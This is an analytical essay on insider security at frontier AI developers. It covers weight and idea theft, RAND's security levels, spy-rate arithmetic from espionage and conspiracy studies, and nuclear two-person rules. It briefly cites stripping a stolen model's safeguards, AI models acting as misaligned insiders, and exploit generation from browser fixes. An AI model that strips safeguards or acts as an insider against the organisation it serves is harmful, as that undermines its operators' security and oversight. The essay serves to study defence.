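# Whether AI developers can be secured against human error and insiders

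## Insiders at AI developers and the argument that securing them is hopeless

Insider security covers every measure against harm from people to whom an organisation has given access to its systems, buildings or knowledge, whether they act by mistake, under deception or pressure, or by choice. Any organisation with something worth stealing has this problem. The companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have an unusual version of it because what they own is mostly digital, was expensive to make, and may be dangerous in other hands.

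Some people think AI developers cannot keep their secrets from a determined government, however much they spend, because someone with access will eventually make a mistake, fall for a trick or change sides. Others reply that nuclear weapons programmes and intelligence agencies face the same problem and have contained it, so securing AI developers is hard but achievable. The two sides often argue about different claims, partly because "hopeless" can mean several things.

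### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, whether or not they intend harm. A malicious insider is one who abuses that access on purpose. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that US government bodies use and reduces it to two elements, which are that a person has authorised access and that they do something that can cause harm. The National Insider Threat Task Force, for example, refers to access that someone uses "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, and the US cybersecurity agency includes carelessness and mistakes.

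Access is a broad notion too. The cybersecurity agency includes a person's "special understanding" of an organisation, which could help that person exploit its weak spots. At AI developers a good part of the value sits in people's heads, so this matters. (Pistillo and colleagues go on to argue that AI models at work inside government networks are insiders as well. The dispute over hopelessness is older than that idea and concerns people.)

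People with access fail in three ways. The most ordinary is a mistake, which can happen without anyone approaching the employee. An engineer might set up a server wrongly, or forget a second copy of a model on an unguarded machine. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists both errors among 38 methods by which attackers could steal an AI model.

Outsiders can also get access by deceiving or pressuring an employee instead of breaking a system, which is called social engineering. Nova DasSarma, a security specialist, describes a typical case in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews. An employee meets someone nice at a party, becomes friends with them, and later lets them into the building when they shouldn't. The friend then plugs in a USB device that gives the attacker access. DasSarma says the people with the most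 access are often the hardest to fool, but an attacker can start with someone in operations or a guard who connects to the company wifi. Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) recounts that in 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ gained its initial access to the chip designer Nvidia purely through social engineering, and stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords.

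Coercion belongs with deception because the employee would have done no harm if left alone, although a coerced employee knows what is going on. RAND's list includes extortion, and Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) mentions employees whose authoritarian home countries press them into spying.

Finally, insiders may betray their employer. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios reported that, according to the indictment, the thefts began in 2021, shortly after a Chinese AI start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer.

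Mistakes happen all the time, and most do little damage. Betrayal is much rarer, but a traitor chooses what to take and when. The claim that somebody will always fail is easiest to believe about mistakes, but the catastrophe people have in mind when they make it usually looks more like betrayal.

### What an insider could take or spoil

The main target for theft is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make an AI model what it is. Whoever copies them has the model. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, cited estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding talent and infrastructure. A thief avoids the cost of training, and running a finished model usually costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also escapes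 the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Ladish's research group did this to Llama 2, an openly available Meta model, for a few hundred dollars.

Algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods that make training cheaper or models better, are much harder to guard because they exist in people's memories as well as in code and documents. RAND confined its study to weights partly for this reason. A model's architecture, its structure before training begins, contains far less information than the weights, and an engineer can memorize it. Many more people also need to know it, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run efficiently.

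An insider can also do damage without stealing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on advanced AI as a national security problem, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe "well-placed or extorted insiders" who tamper with training data or model weights. They add that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. A developer could therefore struggle to tell whether a disappointing model had been sabotaged.

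### RAND's five security levels

Much of the debate uses a scale from RAND's study, which grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In the table, "state actor" means an intelligence service or a group working for a government.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
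| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professionals after an easy opportunity | Individual professional hackers; capable groups that make only a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state actors in their standard operations | Operations that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year |
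| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at SL3, although it warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 covers employees who act alone or for a criminal or commercial buyer. An employee recruited by a major intelligence service falls under SL4 or SL5, because RAND's attacker categories are cumulative and its list of methods includes bribes, extortion and getting a candidate hired. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

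RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developing and installing the missing measures might take, for example, five years. RAND defines the lower levels by what a system can likely stop, but defines an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

The scale is based on expert judgement, not measured rates of theft. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed in quite basic ways about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter for the argument about states. The scale also covers only the theft of weights, so a developer could in principle reach SL5 and still lose its methods or have a training run secretly sabotaged.

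### The argument for hopelessness

No single author sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its various proponents, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developing advanced AI takes many people, and they need access to things worth stealing.
2. Any large group contains some people who make mistakes, believe a lie, or give in to money or pressure.
3. State actors are rich and patient enough to find those people and try them one after another.
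4. What the state wants is digital and small, and nobody can take back a leak.
5. Therefore a state that wants a developer's secrets will get them, and effort spent on stopping it is wasted.

The premise about access is true of some secrets and doubtful for others. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), an early overview by Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, notes that the paper introducing GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and each needing some access to the models. But staff can use a model without being able to copy it. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require anyone to read out the full file, so a developer can have staff work through a restricted interface. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that weights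 cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Developers have no comparable way to protect ideas, because researchers must understand an idea to use it.

Hardly anyone disputes that some people in any large group will fail. Ladish and Heim call human operators "generally the weakest part" of a computing system. Their examples are developers falling for phishing messages, criminals taking over the phone numbers that receive login codes, and callers talking help-desk staff into resetting passwords. These are all cases of deception, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of their post makes a similar point about betrayal, saying that even the NSA and CIA, the American signals and foreign intelligence agencies, have not fully managed to detect and prevent moles.

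RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's remarks implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Once a state has built its tools, each further operation costs far less than the first. RAND's estimates of an attack's chance of success are also for a single operation, and a state that tries many times is more likely to succeed at least once. Ladish points out that even the best state actors have to be somewhat selective, because using an undiscovered software flaw risks exposing it, and a replacement costs millions of dollars to develop. But he expects the leading AI companies to be near the top of their lists of targets.

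The point about size holds for ideas but not for frontier model weights. Those weights run to terabytes, and RAND counts this as an advantage for the defender because a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a small one. A drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket, but copying the data onto it unnoticed is difficult. As for ideas, Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief with a chip maker's secrets still needs resources to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that a thief can put to new use quickly. The argument is also right that leaks are permanent. RAND knows of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

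The premises are fairly well supported, at least for ideas. The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion, which relies on an unlisted premise that one person's failure is enough. If ten people must fail together, or if the person who fails has only limited access, then knowing that somebody will fail tells us little about whether the weights will get out. The LessWrong commenter, a pessimist, describes an alternative in which no individual fully controls any machine, software carries out all operations, and a change needs the agreement of M out of N people, where M is larger than the worst-case number of moles.

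The commenter thinks this is possible but ruinously expensive. It would also require the developer to design its own hardware and software, and the commenter expects the costs to slow a careful developer down while less careful ones move ahead. This version of the pessimistic case depends on whether a company in a race will accept the expense and delay, rather than on human nature.

### What different people infer from it

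People who accept much of the argument draw different conclusions from it. Ladish and Heim say that securing AI development against state actors is extremely difficult and that most comparable attempts have failed, including the Manhattan Project's. They conclude that developers should make an extraordinary effort and start early, with staff training and background checks as essential parts of that effort.

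One reader replied that an AI laboratory could probably harden itself against most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code, because there were too many routes, including insiders who defect and tampering with suppliers. The reader inferred that major states would have to cooperate through treaties or mutually assured destruction. The reader added that espionage can sometimes reduce the danger, since a country that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety.

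Two experts quoted in the Axios report sound pessimistic, but neither concludes there that companies should give up on security. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said it is nearly impossible for companies to guard against all insider threats, which are hard to catch without constant cameras or checks at the door. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, said that even organisations that take the problem seriously "are still being successfully hacked and exploited". The report closes with John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, who points out that some of the most effective measures are cheap. He would start with an inventory of a company's proprietary data and of who can access it.

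Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that closing American models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, models fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. He concluded that the United States and its allies would do better with an open ecosystem, in which companies publish their weights, because if the weights are going to leak anyway, secrecy only handicaps the people at home who would have used them.

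Zuckerberg's later positions are hard to reconcile with that reasoning. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Holding back a model makes sense if secrecy keeps it from somebody. In August 2026 Meta again released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, which Reuters described as smaller than its rivals' leading models. According to Reuters and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he argued for openness alongside the release by citing the danger of leaving AI in the hands of a few. That is a separate argument, which does not depend on how good insider security is.

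Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on the vulnerability of AI developers. They argue that states can spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects with relative ease. To spy on most companies, they write, an attacker needs only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Even a government that buried its data centres underground would face insiders and hackers. They conclude that no state can expect to reach a monopoly on superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

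Yet they still consider information security worthwhile. They want states to keep the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, they list countering insider threats among the open-ended problems that have no purely technical fix, and they reject the open release of advanced American models as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security. They share much of Zuckerberg's 2024 view of what a rival state can do, but they oppose open weights and he supported them. The difference is in which adversaries they worry about. Publishing the weights does little harm if China is the only adversary that matters and will get the model anyway, but if terrorists matter too, publication gives them something they probably could not have stolen.

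Another possible inference is that nobody should train models whose theft would be a disaster. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put this to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Even if the greatest computer security effort in history raised the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, Wiblin said, that would be "peanuts" to a state, so perhaps companies should not train such models, or should move the whole process inside the NSA. This is about the clearest spoken version of the argument, though Wiblin was only testing the view and said he rejects it.

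### The reply in outline

In the comments under the 2022 post, a reply to the reader who saw no path called it an open question whether AI development can be secured. Its writer expected that security was possible with the right resources and environment, but conceded that this might be wrong and proposed treating the claim that a given kind of system can be secured for a given amount of spending as an "untested hypothesis". The reply argued that this was worth finding out because, if nobody can secure the development of very advanced AI, many plans for making it safe will also fail, since they assume that the careful developer keeps control of its own model. Another reader doubted that even the largest technology companies could stop a state-linked attacker from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The response was that an ordinary small or medium-sized company could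 not, but that an extraordinary effort might.

This reply shifts the burden of proof to those who think securing AI developers is hopeless, though it doesn't prove that securing them would work. They have good evidence that organisations under ordinary incentives leak, but much less evidence about organisations that have spent whatever it takes on security.

Ladish discussed the subject again in a February 2024 talk, after he had left Anthropic and while he was running Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, thought they needed SL5, and said he expected that state actors had already stolen weights or other important intellectual property. He still called the problem "not hopeless" and one of the most tractable in AI safety because, unlike making AI systems share human aims, it requires no new fundamental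 science. In his view, somebody has already worked out how to build each component securely, and the remaining work is engineering, recruitment and some new hardware.

He was less optimistic that anybody would pay for it. His rough guess was that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind those that did not. He therefore looked to government. He argued that states have the best attackers and that only they can test a company as a hostile intelligence service would, for instance by placing spies on its staff. Hiring laws also limit what a private employer may ask about a candidate, while a government could screen people and use counter-espionage methods in ways that companies cannot. He did not want to hand the job over entirely, because agencies such as the NSA and the FBI have suffered intrusions themselves and much of the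 best defensive talent works in the technology industry. He favoured some kind of partnership but admitted that he had no clear plan for it.

The plainest appeal to high-security institutions is Karnofsky's answer to Wiblin. He said that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can be too, with a lot of effort, by finding out what the NSA does and adapting it. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the NSA actually being secure. RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and the commenter on LessWrong cites the same agencies as evidence that securing AI developers is hopeless. Anyone using these agencies as an example therefore needs to look closely at what they lost, how often, and how much they managed to protect.

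### Four claims inside the word "hopeless"

People use "impossible" for at least four different claims about securing AI developers, so the disagreement is easier to follow once one asks which claim each person is making.

The mildest version of the argument is that no developer can guarantee that nothing will ever leak. Pugh's remark to Axios amounts to this, and Allen's roughly does too. The optimists accept this as well. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that "you can never get to zero risk", and neither Ladish's nor Karnofsky's case depends on a perfect record. The claim is not by itself a reason to give up, because it is equally true of every institution that keeps secrets with some success.

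A much stronger claim is that a developer cannot keep its weights from a determined state for long enough to matter. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter implies this, and the pessimist on LessWrong comes close, seeing little hope of success "against hostile nation-states". Hendrycks and colleagues treat stealing weights as an option for rival states, so they probably agree, though only where states are concerned. RAND and Ladish made similar claims, but only about conditions at the time. In 2024 RAND thought it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and Ladish thought companies would fail on their current course. Both described work that could change this.

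Karnofsky rejects the claim because, with very powerful systems, a delay of a few months may be "long enough" to be decisive. By the time the thief succeeds, the developer may have a better model. Nevo's interview shows the limit of that reply. If the fear is that somebody will use the stolen model to do something terrible, the developer having a stronger one a few months later does not help. Delay is worth a lot in a race between countries but much less against misuse, unless the defenders use the time to prepare.

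Some people also claim that developers cannot keep their ideas from states, which is a good deal easier to defend than the claim about weights. The reader who saw no way to protect source code from the best-resourced states holds this position. RAND's remarks on architecture support it, as does the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that spying on most AI companies takes a single software flaw. Ladish included "crucial intellectual property" among the things that states will be able to steal unless something changes. Not everyone thinks this matters. Another commenter on LessWrong agreed that state attacks are extremely hard to guard against but thought that very little of the research that advances AI spreads between researchers through espionage. Someone can accept that ideas will leak and still believe that securing the weights is well worth the money, so the debate would be clearer if more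 people said whether they mean weights or ideas.

The most extreme claim is that security cannot make theft any slower, more expensive or riskier. Step 5 of the argument needs something like it, since effort that does any of these things is not wasted. Almost nobody who argues under their own name holds this view. Wiblin, in his billion-dollar example, grants that security raises the price and asks whether a state would care. Zuckerberg complained in 2024 that companies were far from making theft harder, which presumes that they could. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protection can keep weights from rogue actors. Karnofsky rejects the claim outright. He argues that a really difficult theft gives the thief chances to make mistakes, and that a state that can steal a model only at the risk of getting caught is in a different position from one that can steal it undetected.

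Some of the experts RAND interviewed came closest to defending the extreme claim. They maintained that no system could ever significantly hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND does not name them or give their reasons. Other interviewees thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker.

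## Estimating how often a trusted person will betray the organisation

The argument for hopelessness assumes that any large group contains somebody who will fail. How much that should worry a developer depends on how large the group is and how often its members fail, and a short formula connects the two. Suppose that N people have access to something worth stealing, and that each has the same chance p of betraying the organisation in a given year, whatever the others do. One person stays loyal for the year with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay loyal with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one betrayal is therefore:

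1 − (1 − p)^N

If 3,000 people have access and p, the chance that any one of them betrays the organisation in a given year, is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one betrayal that year is about 3%. It rises to 26% if p is 1 in 10,000, and to 95% if p is 1 in 1,000. These values lead to opposite conclusions about whether the organisation can be secured against insiders, but nobody could tell from experience which is right, because even at 1 in 1,000, a manager with a hundred staff would see a betrayal only about once in ten years.

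If only 50 people have access, the chance of a betrayal in a given year is about 5% when each person's chance is 1 in 1,000, and 0.5% when it is 1 in 10,000. A developer with a short access list can therefore face less risk at the higher rate than one with a long list faces at the lower rate. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, the expected number of betrayals in a year. Cutting access from 3,000 people to 50 reduces the risk as much as making every employee sixty times less likely to betray the organisation, and a developer has more control over its access list than over how trustworthy its employees are. This arithmetic underlies the demand by some of RAND's interviewees that at most a few dozen people have access to weights.

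N differs for each secret. A company might employ 3,000 people, of whom 50 can copy the weights and several hundred understand a new training method. The formula gives the chance that someone betrays the company, and the chance of losing the weights is lower if nobody can take them without an accomplice. For honest mistakes, p is so much larger that a small N hardly helps. If one employee in fifty fell for a trick each year, a group of 50 would have a 64% chance of at least one such mistake in a year.

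### What the record of American espionage suggests

One way to estimate p is to count people caught spying. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The report was written for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies why trusted people betray their employers. According to its tables, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance (permission to see classified information) when they began, 62 did not, and the status of 9 is unknown. That makes about two new spies a year among people with clearances.

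Calculating a rate requires dividing by the number of clearance holders, which has changed a good deal over seven decades. If the average was one million, p is about 1 in 500,000 a year, and if it was four million, p is about 1 in 2 million. At either rate, a group of 3,000 would have at most a 0.6% chance of a betrayal each year. If those figures carried over to AI developers, the argument for hopelessness would be much weaker, at least for betrayal.

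This estimate counts only known spies. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly cases that nobody has made public and more that nobody has uncovered. For p to be as high as 1 in 100,000, there would have to be 5 to 20 actual spies for each known one, depending on the number of clearance holders. For p to be 1 in 10,000, there would have to be 50 to 200. The first seems possible, but the second would mean that American counter-intelligence catches at most 2% of spies.

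The spies missing from the record probably also differ from the known ones. Among the cases where Herbig could determine how the person started spying, 120 had volunteered and 87 had been recruited by someone else. Volunteers most often contacted a foreign embassy, although the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies they are likely to approach. In the 1980s, when many new spies were young soldiers who wanted money, the authorities intercepted 39% of all new spies before they had passed anything on. Spies whom a foreign service has chosen and trained should be harder to catch, so the record probably contains too many amateurs.

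The data are least complete for the most recent years. Some people who began spying decades earlier were discovered only after 2008. Herbig finds it heartening that the share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began from 1990 on. The data may exaggerate that fall, since a person who began in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and spies who are still undetected are not counted.

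Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and 10 relied on what they remembered from earlier access. An engineer who leaves an AI developer can no longer copy its weights but still knows its methods. So for the theft of ideas, N includes former employees and keeps growing even if the company stops hiring.

### Grimes's leak rate and its critics

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, approached the question from another direction. He wanted to know whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. In his model a leak by any one participant ends the secret, whether that person meant to leak or not, so his p covers blunders as well as betrayal. The chance of exposure after t years is:

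L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the NSA | 30,000 | 6 | about 1 in 244,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | about 1 in 238,000 |
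| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | about 1 in 4,100 |

By the simple formula, a group of 3,000 has a 1.2% chance of a leak in a year at the lowest of these rates and a 52% chance at the highest. The highest rate is sixty times the lowest, so 50 people at Grimes's highest rate are about as likely to produce a leak as 3,000 people at his lowest.

Grimes also attributes much of the risk to the number of people involved. At his lowest estimated leak rate, the chance of exposure stays within 5% if a secret involves no more than about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years, or 125 for a century. He suspects that some conspiracies stay secret because few people know about them, and that their members are no more discreet than anyone else.

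Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the estimates aren't very reliable. Grimes used three very dissimilar cases, all of them exposed, and nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Such a sample overstates how often people leak. Grimes admits this is possible but thinks his high headcounts outweigh it, because assuming that more people knew a secret lowers the estimated chance that each person would leak it. For PRISM, he counted the entire NSA staff, though he says far fewer would have known about the programme.

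Hagen also objects to those headcounts, which strongly affect the result. If 1,000 people knew about PRISM, Grimes's method gives a rate of about 1 in 8,000, thirty times his published figure. The FBI estimate varies even more. Grimes used 500 forensic staff and six years, but he also mentions that 28 agents did the disputed hair analysis and that the laboratory had existed for 66 years. Counting only the 28 agents gives about 1 in 230, and counting all 500 people over the full 66 years gives about 1 in 47,000. Grimes's method can put p anywhere in that range for a single case, so it can't settle an argument in which a factor of ten changes the conclusion.

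Hagen also reports an objection by another critic, Dentith, that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen thinks this objection only partly succeeds, because all three worked inside the institutions. Whether they took part hardly matters for insider security, since an insider only needs access. Their motives matter more, because all three told the public about something they thought was wrong, which is quite different from secretly selling a company's model. A developer with nothing scandalous to hide might have few whistleblowers but still be as exposed to theft as other developers.

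Three days after publication, a reader called nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that Grimes's equations go wrong when the number of people changes over time. His original curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, but the chance that a secret has ever leaked cannot fall. Grimes replaced the equations that March in *Correction* (2016). The corrected version adds up the risk over time, which is also the right way to treat a growing company. A developer that gives 500 people access in its first year, 1,000 in its second and 2,000 in its third accumulates 3,500 person-years. At a rate of 1 betrayal per 10,000 person-years, the chance of at least one betrayal is 30%.

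The correction did not change Grimes's results for groups of constant size, but his formula also oddly uses the one-year probability φ as a rate. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the chance of a leak in the first year cannot exceed 63%, however many people know the secret. For 3,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, Grimes's formula gives 61%, while the simple formula gives 95%. The two formulas give nearly the same result when the risk is low.

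### Why an average misleads about an AI developer

Even a perfect count of American spies would describe a different population from AI staff. Most clearance holders know nothing that a foreign state would go to great lengths to get, whereas the few dozen or few hundred people who can reach a frontier model's weights are obvious targets. Herbig's figures allow a rough adjustment for this. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of her 209 offenders, and the rest volunteered, came in through friends or relatives, or started in ways she could not establish. If foreign services tried ten times as hard to recruit AI staff, and recruitment rose in proportion, the total number of offenders would be about three and a half times as high. If they tried a hundred times as hard, it would be 28 times as high. The total rises less than the effort because only the recruited cases increase.

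Suppose that four spies in five are never caught and that foreign services press AI staff a hundred times as hard as the average clearance holder. The rates above then put p between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 3,600. The yearly chance of at least one betrayal is between 19% and 57% for 3,000 people, and between 0.4% and 1.4% for 50. These results are not forecasts, because the inputs are guesses. They do show that a very low rate of known spying is compatible with a serious risk at a large AI developer, and that the risk is still modest if few people have access.

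High salaries offer less protection than one might hope, because money was a motive for only 28% of Herbig's most recent group. Divided loyalty was the next most common motive, at 22%, and 68% of the group received no payment.

An average also hides differences between people, which an adversary can exploit. Suppose that 2,990 of the 3,000 employees each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of betraying the organisation in a given year, while the other ten, perhaps in debt or bitter about a lost promotion, each have a 1 in 100 chance. The average is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of at least one betrayal is 12%, with the ten accounting for more than three quarters of that risk. If a foreign service identifies the ten and raises each one's chance to 1 in 10, the overall chance rises to about 66%, even though the other 2,990 are as loyal as before. A base rate from a population that nobody targeted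 in this way will understate the risk.

The ten may not be the same people from one year to the next. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI systems, note that most known insiders turned only after they had joined. They consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, to be potentially the most harmful. A patient adversary can wait until someone with the right access is going through a difficult time and may be easier to recruit.

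A short access list gives a foreign service fewer people to study, which somewhat weakens the case for restricting access. If cutting access to 50 people led the service to press each of them until each had a 1 in 100 chance of betraying the organisation in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one betrayal would be 39%. Still, cutting access from 3,000 people to 50 lowers the risk unless it makes each remaining person about sixty times more likely to betray, and the service first has to find out who the 50 are.

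The assumption that people act independently is doubtful as well. Friends or relatives brought in 30 of the 87 recruits in Herbig's data. For a given average p, such clustering makes it less likely that there is any traitor but more likely that there are two at once, which weakens safeguards that depend on a second person's honesty.

### How long the secret has to last

Hagen observes that a conspiracy can come to light and still have succeeded, since it only has to stay secret until its members have what they want. A developer's secrets are similar in that many of them lose their value with time. Over T years, with N and p constant, the chance of at least one betrayal becomes:

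1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

| People with access | Yearly chance per person | Four months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 5% | 22% |

The four-month figure in the table comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. They found that since January the open models had trailed by an average of four months on Epoch's index of general capability. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months.

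A lag this short limits what a thief can gain. Someone who steals a model on the day of its release is about four months ahead of anyone who waits for a free equivalent, and taking two months to get the weights out cuts that lead to two months. The thief also has to find computers to run the model. For a company that wants a cheap chatbot, this gain is hardly worth the risk of prison. A state may decide the theft is worthwhile if it believes, as Karnofsky does of very powerful systems, that a few months could be decisive.

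The four-month estimate may be too low. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers also use their models internally before releasing them, and an insider can steal a model during that time.

A short lag lowers the chance of theft less than the table suggests, because an undetected traitor can steal each new model as it appears. Of the 155 people in Herbig's data who passed on information, 117 continued for at least a year and 56 for at least five. If traitors typically go undetected for five years, anyone who turned in the past five years can take today's model. With 3,000 people and a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a traitor is in place at some point during a model's four months of value is then about 80%, compared with the 10% in the table. If the developer catches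 traitors within a year, the chance falls to about 33%, so the speed of detection can matter more than how soon secrets lose their value.

A short lag does little to reduce the risk of misuse, because someone planning one attack needs to steal a dangerous model only once. The relevant lag is also in specific capabilities, such as cyber, rather than in general capability. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

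Another Epoch study from the same month illustrates how such a delay helps defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the hole. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can now download a model that does this. While only closed models have such an ability, their developers can watch for misuse and software makers have time to speed up their updates. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use the ability immediately, and defenders might not know that an attacker had it.

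The lag also ends only if somebody chooses to publish an equivalent model. If a model could help people build biological weapons, responsible developers might agree never to release an equivalent, or governments might forbid it. No open model would then make the secret worthless, so the developer would have to keep it for many years. Over ten years, at a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one betrayal is 95% among 3,000 people and 5% among 50. A short access list therefore matters much more for such a model than for one that anybody will be able to match within months.

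## Judging the record of nuclear and intelligence institutions

Karnofsky's appeal to the NSA is only as strong as the security record of such institutions. They have guarded nuclear weapons for decades without a known theft, but some of their own counterintelligence staff sold secrets for years. An AI developer's situation is much closer to some of these cases than to others.

### Custody of American nuclear weapons

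No American nuclear weapon is publicly known to have been stolen in roughly eighty years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) groups the protections into engineered features, guards and fences, and administrative procedures, two of which deal directly with insiders.

Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or its controls, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Weapons handlers follow the rule routinely, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people, as the Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn noted in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

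The Personnel Reliability Program applies to anyone whose duties involve nuclear weapons, the systems that control them or special nuclear material, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025). A commander decides whether to certify each person who joins a nuclear unit and can later suspend or withdraw the certification. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists possible grounds, including mental health problems, unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, drug or alcohol misuse, crimes and security violations. The standards also apply off duty. Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program* describes supervisors, medical staff and colleagues watching for problems, and each person must report changes in their own life that could affect their work.

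At the end of 2016 the programme covered 10,603 people, and a separate Air Force scheme covered another 36,464 who guard the weapons. The programme's manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015), includes a format for an annual status report, but a recent public count of how many people lose their certification each year is hard to find. Even a published count would be ambiguous, since a high number could mean careful supervision or poor selection.

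The programme misses some people. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, looked at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. According to the summary in Schouten's *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019), just over a fifth of the base's 5,000 service members were certified, and within one year four of those certified committed acts of violence: a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. That is about 1 certified person in 250, though one base in one year is a small sample. No weapon is known to have gone missing, which fits the idea that custody does not depend on every individual being reliable. But Schouten mentions no attempt to take one, so Bangor is only weak evidence about how well the other defences work.

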